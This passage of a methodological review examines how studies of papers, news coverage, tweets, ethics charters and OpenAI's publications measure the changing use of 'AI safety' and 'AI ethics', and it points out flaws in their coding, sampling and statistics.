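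The annotators wrote their own label for each paper's aim instead of choosing from a fixed list. Dönmez and Falenska then merged the 25 labels into broader groups, for example placing "sexism" and "hate" under toxicity. The most common label was "underspecified", given to 69 papers, about a quarter of the set, whose abstracts did not clearly state an aim. "Safety" came next with 62. If the annotators had been required to give every paper a definite aim, these unclear papers would have been counted under aims such as safety or fairness, and those totals would have looked more reliable than they are.

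Annotators agreed more after discussing their disagreements. The average kappa between pairs of annotators on whether a paper was about alignment rose from 0.55 for a first batch of 50 abstracts to 0.80 for a second batch, coded after the discussion. Kappa on whether a paper had a social aspect rose from 0.57 to 0.73. Because the second batch was new, these scores are better evidence of agreement than scores that people revise after seeing someone else's answer. But they don't measure agreement on the labels for a paper's aim, on which the main result depends.

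### What a fixed definition can measure

The three studies that compare the fields all find that ethics and safety researchers work largely apart. In Silva and Oduro's data, for instance, only 63 of the 2,182 safety papers appeared at an ethics conference. The studies disagree much more about the size of safety research, because they define it differently.

| Study | What makes a paper "safety" | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
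|---|---|---|---|
| Silva and Oduro | A narrow definition, applied by a language model | 2,182 | 4,226 |
| Roytburg and Miller | A broad definition, combined with keywords | 2,874 | 2,959 |
| Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh | Its laboratory or author, or an earlier collection | 1,780 | 1,775 |

None of these designs can detect a change in the meaning of "AI safety". Silva and Oduro use a fixed definition, so only the number of papers that meet it can change. They also took that definition largely from company policies and research agendas published in 2025. A researcher in 2020 may well have used "AI safety" to mean making vision systems robust, which Silva and Oduro classify as reliability in their codebook.

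Suppose that 100 papers in 2020 and 100 in 2025 describe their subject as "AI safety". In 2020, 80 are about the robustness of narrow systems and 20 are about the dangers of highly capable ones. In 2025, the numbers are reversed. The dominant meaning of the phrase has changed, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two years' distributions of meanings is 0.28 bits. Sorting the papers with the codebook would show only that safety research had grown from 20 papers to 80.

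More detailed codes can reveal changes within a class. Between 2020 and 2025, interpretability and monitoring fell from 56 to 33 percent of Silva and Oduro's safety papers, while work on attacking, testing and constraining models rose from 18 to 60 percent. Agent foundations, the mathematical theory of idealized agents, fell from 17.6 to 0.6 percent. There were only 34 safety papers in 2020, so the number on agent foundations actually rose from six to about eight, and its share fell because other subjects grew much faster. The mix of safety research had plainly changed by 2025, but the definition covers all of these subjects in both years, so the shift can't show whether anyone had changed their mind about what counts as safety.

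To find that out, a study would have to record both what authors call their work and the category it falls under in the codebook, then compare the two year by year. Silva and Oduro have already collected something close to this, using the model to label whether the abstract of each paper they kept described harm in the vocabulary of safety, ethics, both or neither. If papers on one narrow subject, such as toxic output from chatbots, moved from the vocabulary of ethics to that of safety, the change would be much better evidence of a shift in meaning than the rise from 0.5 to 6.4 percent.

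## Public debate about AI in the press, on social media and in company statements

Most people learn about AI from newspapers, social media and the companies that sell it, rather than from conference papers. Because articles, posts and company statements have dates, researchers can use them to find out when a term or worry became common, who adopted it and which other concerns came with it. Inferring what readers believed or why the coverage changed is much harder.

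### Three decades of the *New York Times*

Fast and Horvitz (2017), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, collected more than 3 million articles that the *New York Times* published from January 1986 to mid-2016. They kept every paragraph containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", more than 8,000 in all. For each paragraph, three online workers rated how relevant it was to AI and how optimistic it was about AI's future, then marked which of eight hopes and seven concerns it expressed, if any.

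The share of articles discussing AI reached its lowest point in 1995 and rose steeply from late 2009. Throughout the three decades, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one, but some worries grew. The share of AI articles that mentioned losing control of AI more than tripled between the 1980s and the 2010s. Journalists also wrote more often that AI would take jobs and less often that it would make work easier. Hopes for AI in healthcare and education rose too. Complaints that AI was making too little progress peaked in 1988, early in a slump known as the AI winter.

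A single score for tone would have hidden most of this. The tone ratings were also fairly rough, since workers agreed only 70 percent of the time on whether a text was optimistic or pessimistic, compared with 97 percent on whether it was about AI.

The tripling may partly reflect how Fast and Horvitz classified articles. They counted an article as expressing a worry if at least one worker ticked that worry for at least one paragraph, so articles with more paragraphs about AI had more chances to qualify. If each paragraph had a 2 percent chance of getting the "loss of control" label, about 4 percent of articles with two AI paragraphs would count, compared with 11 percent of articles with six. Fast and Horvitz don't report whether articles came to contain more paragraphs about AI. The share of paragraphs with the label would have been a useful check.

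They also report that ethical concerns became more common, but they defined this concern as the worry that AI "lacks ethical reasoning", with harmful results. One of their examples is a 2015 article about the fear that machines will make decisions without any morality. In the terms used earlier for "AI ethics", this is concern about machine conduct. Their list had no entry for bias, privacy or surveillance, so a story about racially biased software might have counted as pessimistic but not as ethical. The trend therefore can't show when newspapers began covering the harms that deployed systems do to people.

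The examples of AI that journalists wrote about also changed, and what they meant by the term may have changed too. Fast and Horvitz identified the subject keywords most strongly associated with AI articles in each period, including "space weapons" in the late 1980s, "chess" in the late 1990s, "search engines" in the late 2000s and "driverless vehicles" after 2010. Fear of losing control of AI could therefore be about missile defence in one decade and cars in another.

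Studies of AI in the press give less independent confirmation than their number suggests, because several rely mainly on the same newspaper. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, point out that the *New York Times* is the dominant source in six of the most comprehensive studies. They also cite a study of four outlets in which one journalist, Cade Metz, wrote more than 200 of the 3,098 articles. In a sample like that, a change in one reporter's interests could look like a change in the public debate.

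### Coverage since ChatGPT

Studies of more recent coverage use different measures, so their results can't be used to extend Fast and Horvitz's graphs. Ryazanov and colleagues collected 5,846 articles mentioning AI from 18 popular free news sites, published in the six months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 and the six months after. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842, a little more than sixfold, although they call the rise tenfold in their abstract.

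They then used a program to label the semantic frames in every sentence that mentioned AI. Frames related to danger rose from 1.76 to 2.19 percent of all frames, an increase of about a quarter. The share of frames for warning tripled. The share of articles with at least one danger-related frame also rose, from 37.7 to 44.8 percent, but this is weaker evidence because the average article came to mention AI a third more often.

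Ryazanov and colleagues also had two people read 400 sentences containing danger-related frames, half from each period. One reader judged that AI was the source of the danger in 35 percent of the earlier sentences and 64 percent of the later ones. The other reader's figures were 31 and 67.5 percent. In the earlier sentences, AI was more often neutral or a protection against some other danger. Both readers counted roughly twice as many threats with no specified harm in the later sentences.

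This is good evidence that the language around AI became more alarmed, but the mix of outlets also changed. Only about 1 percent of the Fox News articles and 3.5 percent of those on the aggregator MSN came from before the launch, and the five Indian sites had published very little about AI before then. Comparing the two periods within each outlet would show how much of the change in language came from the changing mix of outlets.

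The tone before ChatGPT is also disputed. Vicsek et al. (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, coded 208 articles from the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* from the year before generative AI took off. They found mostly cautious coverage that emphasized everyday uses over speculative futures. Articles were more positive when the only people discussing an AI tool were its developers or vendors. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a similar result for leading American, Dutch and Brazilian newspapers between 2020 and 2023. Neither finding contradicts Ryazanov and colleagues, who excluded paywalled newspapers, including the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*. Coverage may have turned sharply towards alarm on free news sites but not in those newspapers.

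An article's caution about AI may also reflect the newspaper's habits more than AI itself. Piper and Pearman (2026) tested this in *The Many Morals of AI* with 8,924 articles about AI, published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 English-language news organizations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. They had two language models summarize the moral of each story and rate its tone. North American articles were more likely to have cautionary morals about risk, exploitation and greed.

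For comparison, Piper and Pearman used 4,000 articles from their search that were not mainly about AI. Some mentioned AI in passing, and others matched because they mentioned Air India. In North America, the estimated chance of a negative tone was 33.1 percent for articles about AI and 40.8 percent for the comparison articles. In the other regions, it was between 12.8 and 14.7 percent for articles about AI and between 14.9 and 24.5 percent for the comparison articles. North American journalists were more negative about AI than journalists elsewhere, but less negative than they were about other subjects.

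When Piper and Pearman adjusted for tone, the gap in cautionary morals between North America and the other regions shrank from 15.1 percentage points to 5.0. That adjustment probably removes some of the caution they wanted to explain, because a story that warns people to be careful will usually have a negative tone. The comparison with other news is more convincing, and studies of change over time would benefit from one too. Fast and Horvitz rated only texts about AI. If newspapers wrote more about job losses in every industry after 2008, for example, some of the growing worry about AI and work could be part of that wider trend.

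Shares of coverage can also mislead when researchers track several harms at once. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts reports of AI incidents into 14 themes and finds that some themes take up a growing share of coverage while others decline. Because the shares must add up to 100 percent, a surge of reports about fake videos could lower the share for privacy even if journalists reported more privacy incidents.

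### "AI ethics" on Twitter

News studies usually collect articles about AI and look for ethical concerns in them. In *Mapping AI Ethics Narratives*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2024) instead searched for ethics labels, collecting 539,743 English-language tweets from 2015 to 2022 with hashtags such as #EthicalAI. One language model condensed the tweets into key phrases, and another grouped these into 7 broad topics and 64 narrower ones.

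There were few such tweets in 2015 and 2016. The number rose from 2017, peaked in early 2020, fell slightly and then stayed fairly steady. Wei and colleagues suggest that the pandemic drew attention away from AI ethics. That may be right, but they don't compare the number of these tweets with the total number of tweets or with the number on other subjects. Some people might also have kept discussing the same things under another hashtag, such as #ResponsibleAI, which would have lowered the count without any loss of interest.

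More than 90 percent of the tweets fell under the topic "Legal & Ethical". This is weak evidence of the public's priorities, because the collection included only tweets with a hashtag about ethics.

Wei and colleagues also present a year-by-year "evolution" of the debate, but it is largely a product of their method. They began with "Internet", the most common topic in January 2015. For each year, they chose the five topics closest in meaning to the starting topic, then used one of those five as the next year's starting topic. They excluded topics that had already appeared, so the topics had to change every year even if most people kept discussing the same thing.

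By 2022 this procedure had reached "Molecular Biology" and "Ergonomic Design". Wei and colleagues link that year's topics to advances in predicting protein structures and mapping the human genome. People interested in AI ethics are unlikely to have turned to ergonomics, so the sequence is better understood as a series of related words to which major news events were added afterwards.

In the map of sentiment in the United States, the same five states had the most positive tweets and the most negative ones. Wei and colleagues interpret this as a sign of consistently intense feeling. But California, New York and Texas have large populations, so they would probably lead both lists even if their residents felt no more strongly than anyone else. Dividing each state's counts by its total number of tweets would show whether strong feeling was more common in those states.

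### Media reports and charters

*Using KeyGraph and ChatGPT to Detect and Track Topics Related to AI* (2025) looks for change over a shorter period, from 2022 to 2024. The researchers selected 24 reports and articles on AI ethics, eight for each year, from news media, universities and nonprofit organizations. A program called KeyGraph linked keywords that occurred together and marked rarer words that connected several groups of keywords. ChatGPT then described each group's topic. The paper reports a shift from technical risks to governance, public trust and the regulation of generative AI, while "bias", "privacy" and "ethics" recurred every year.

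The shift is plausible, but eight texts a year are too few to establish it. If three of the eight texts from 2022 and six of the eight from 2024 dealt mainly with governance, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 31 percent of the time. The researchers also chose the texts themselves, favouring broad reports on global trends, and adjusted KeyGraph's settings until the results made sense to them. Readers can't tell how much the trend depends on those choices.

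The paper also reports "semantic stability", based on similarity scores of about 0.81 to 0.83. These scores compare summaries that two language models wrote from the same groups of keywords. They show that the two models' summaries were similar, but they don't show that the debate itself was stable.

For *Mapping AI Ethics* (2024), Gornet, Delarue and colleagues collected 436 charters and manifestos on AI ethics from companies, governments, universities and other organizations. They divided the texts into 40-word passages and grouped those with similar vocabulary. Apart from a group of generic words, they found three broad vocabularies: one technical, one regulatory, and one concerned with business and innovation.

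Some words belonged mainly to one vocabulary. Documents about "explainable AI", for example, were mostly technical. But engineers, regulators and businesses had all adopted the words "transparency" and "trust". When Gornet and colleagues looked only at documents that mentioned transparency or trust, they found much the same vocabularies as in the full collection.

People can use the same word but disagree about what it means. An engineer might call a system transparent if experts can inspect how it works, while a lawyer might mean that companies tell people what data they collect. Gornet and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that "privacy" and "fairness" may have different meanings in the European Union and China. Their own counts show that the words spread across different kinds of documents, but not that the meanings differed. Showing that would require comparing individual uses,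 for instance by asking annotators to rate pairs of passages from different vocabularies.

Gornet and colleagues studied documents they considered AI ethics charters and report that words such as "ethics" and "ethical" appeared in 81.6 percent of them. The percentage probably covers only the documents whose text the software could read. It can't cover all 436, because that would be 356 documents, and the most widespread word, "use", appeared in only 331. Even so, the figure suggests that some organizations wrote such charters without using any of these words.

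People can also use the label "AI ethics" without approving of it. Gornet and colleagues write in a footnote that the term is loaded, partly because it draws attention to making AI ethical instead of to the people and institutions behind it. They use it because it is the most common term.

Their collection also can't show change over time, since they did not analyse the charters by date and knew of nobody who had. They discarded drafts and kept only the latest versions, so tracing how an organization revised its wording would require recovering the earlier ones.

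### Ethics and safety in OpenAI's texts

A single company's statements avoid some of these problems because the speaker stays the same while the vocabulary changes. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) examines what OpenAI published between December 2015 and July 2025. Its main collection of 454 documents consists of 424 articles from the company's website and 30 research publications that use a word such as "ethics" or "ethical".

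Only 16 of the 424 web articles (3.8 percent) contained such a word, and 11 of those used it once. One of the articles with the most uses announced the appointment of a compliance officer who had been "Chief Ethics and Compliance Officer" at Uber. "Safe" and its variants, by contrast, appeared 687 times in 2024 alone. The table shows how many times selected terms appeared in web articles.

| Term | 2017 | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
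|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Safe", "safety" | 16 | 121 | 64 | 384 | 687 |
| "Risk" | 0 | 19 | 45 | 203 | 386 |
| "Policy" | 143 | 27 | 20 | 92 | 122 |
| "Alignment" | 0 | 5 | 57 | 37 | 40 |
| "Responsible" | 0 | 8 | 5 | 50 | 28 |
| "Governance" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 33 | 18 |
| "Ethics" | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 7 |

Wilfley and colleagues conclude that OpenAI absorbed ethics into the language of safety and alignment, and that it increasingly leaves out an ethics vocabulary. The articles on its website do not show "safety" replacing an earlier language of ethics. The word "ethics" did not appear in them before 2019, and its highest count, seven, came in the same year as the peak for "safe". The company may have preferred "safety" from the start.

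Wilfley and colleagues also don't divide the counts by the amount of text. From 2022 to 2024, the counts rose for every term in the table except "alignment". OpenAI may have published more, and after ChatGPT it had a popular product whose risks it needed to discuss.

Comparing two words within the same years avoids this problem. From 2019 to 2021, "ethics" appeared 5 times and "safe" 172 times, a ratio of about 1 to 34. From 2023 to mid-2025, "ethics" appeared 11 times and "safe" 1,393 times, or about 1 to 127. This suggests that "ethics" lost ground relative to "safe", but the earlier ratio depends on only five mentions of "ethics".

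The numbers for "ethics" may not measure the same thing as those for the other terms. They total 16 for the whole period, which is also the number of articles that contained the word or a variant. But Wilfley and colleagues write that 5 of those articles used it two or three times, which would give at least 21 mentions. The row may leave out "ethical", or it may count articles instead of mentions.

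"Alignment" is a better candidate for displacement. In 2022 it was almost as common as "safe", with 57 mentions to 64. Two years later, "alignment" had 40 mentions and "safe" had 687. But even this could reflect a change of subject, from research on alignment methods to announcements about products and security.

The phrases around "safety" also suggest that the subjects OpenAI wrote about changed. In 2019, they included the name of Safety Gym, a set of simulated environments in which researchers trained and tested AI systems. From 2020 to 2022, they included "safety bounty" and "safety incident". Later phrases included "safety testing" and the name of a safety and security committee. Some of these newer subjects hardly existed at the company in 2019.

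"Policy" is an even clearer case. In OpenAI's articles from 2017 and 2018, it usually had its technical meaning in reinforcement learning, the rule by which a system chooses its next action. By 2023 and 2024, it increasingly referred to rules for users and proposals for governments. The dominant sense changed, although both senses existed throughout and neither engineers nor officials had to change how they used the word. A graph of the counts would show the word's frequency falling and recovering, but not this change in meaning.

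On balance, the growing volume of text about new subjects explains most of the rise in "safe" better than a retreat from "ethics" does. OpenAI may still have replaced some of the language of ethics with that of safety. As with research papers, following one recurring subject, such as offensive or discriminatory output, would show whether it did.

Research publications used the language of ethics more often. Wilfley and colleagues found an ethics word in 31 of the 180 they reviewed (17.2 percent). They suggest that academic readers expect at least some reference to ethics. Length may also matter, because a long technical report is more likely to include any given word than a short announcement. Two of the three publications with the most ethics words had authors from outside the company, which fits the idea that outside researchers brought the vocabulary with them.

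Wilfley and colleagues go further and report significant "ethics washing", the use of ethical language as cover for ordinary business. Their evidence does not support this charge well, because the company they studied almost never writes about ethics. It could be using the word "safety" for the same purpose, but to show that, they would have to compare the company's promises with its conduct, and they studied only its texts.

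Company websites also change after publication. Wilfley and colleagues found that OpenAI first tagged its 2023 article "Planning for AGI and beyond" as "Safety & Alignment" and later changed the tag to "Safety". A researcher who collected only the current page would have assigned the later tag to the original publication date. Archived copies are safer, especially in disputes about which words a company used first.

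### Robots and recycling

Earlier debates about technology give some sense of how much of this is specific to AI. Fast and Horvitz looked at short summaries of *New York Times* articles from 1956 to 1986, of which 247 mentioned robots and only 40 mentioned AI. They labelled the subjects by hand because there were too few summaries for their usual measures.

In the 1950s, journalists mostly used "robot" in connection with weapons, and one described the guided missile as an "almost human robot of the skies". In the 1960s and 1970s, they often applied the word to spacecraft. The first report of a robot killing a factory worker appeared in the early 1980s, as did the first article expressing concern that people would lose their jobs to AI. Concerns about robots changed as different machines entered the news, and concerns about AI later changed in much the same way. A reader today might not call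 a guided missile a robot at all, so the range of things the word refers to may also have changed.

The history of recycling is a closer parallel to the rivalry between "ethics" and "safety". Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, recount a case study by the sociologist Michael Lounsbury and colleagues. In the decades after the Second World War, the American waste industry commonly used "resource recovery" for both recycling and burning rubbish. Supporters of recycling promoted the phrase "resource recovery and recycling", which distinguished recycling from burning, and recycling then expanded rapidly.

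In that case, historians can identify the people who wanted a new label and what they hoped to gain from it. A count of the two phrases could have dated the change but would not have shown that people campaigned for it. Similarly, if a company's staff deliberately chose "safety" over "ethics" when writing about AI, the best evidence would be drafts, internal guidelines or interviews with the people who wrote its public statements.

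### From texts to opinions and causes

Fast and Horvitz tested whether the worries they found in the *New York Times* extended beyond the newspaper. They trained a program on their labelled paragraphs to recognize fear of losing control of AI, then applied it to Reddit posts from 2010 to 2015 that mentioned "artificial intelligence". The share of posts expressing this fear followed a trend similar to the newspaper's. In a sample of 100 posts, the program's precision was 0.8, meaning that about four in five of the posts it flagged expressed the fear.

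The Reddit posts are useful evidence that the worry extended beyond one newspaper's staff. But they are not an independent measure of public opinion, because Reddit users often discuss the news, and people who post about AI are unlikely to resemble the general public. Surveys that asked the same questions every year would be much better. Fast and Horvitz cite polls that broadly agree with their results, but nobody had repeated those polls over time.

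*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, reports that in European survey data, differences in how the media present AI are linked to differences in what people think of it. Surveys alone can't show whether coverage changes people's minds, because people also choose newspapers that suit their existing views, and editors try to give readers what they want. To separate these effects, researchers would need to follow the same people over time or randomly assign them different articles to read.

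The causes of a change in coverage are just as hard to establish. The launch of ChatGPT almost certainly explains much of the jump in the number of articles, because the timing fits and at most of the sites more than half of the later articles mentioned ChatGPT. The more alarmed tone is harder to explain, because journalists may have become more worried or may have reported warnings from prominent people more often. Ryazanov and colleagues found that expert and political voices became more prominent after the launch, but they make no formal claim about what caused the change in language.

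Interviews can help show what people mean by the terms they use in public debate. Anthis and colleagues combined 371,312 newspaper articles and 1.39 million tweets with 57 interviews with AI professionals from 2021 and 2023. A computer model found themes such as "Bias" and "Ethical Guidelines" in the texts, and the interviews revealed disagreements within those themes. Some participants blamed biased data for biased systems, while others said developers could not excuse themselves so easily.

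One participant, whom the researchers call Paul, had served on the AI ethics committee of a large international organization. Paul thought the members could have agreed on some basic standards, but others were frustrated that they could not make AI itself a moral agent. Paul said the committee was trying to do ethics for AI without having worked out ethics for human beings. The members reached a stalemate and proposed no standard, so a count of AI ethics charters would miss their dispute over what AI ethics was about.
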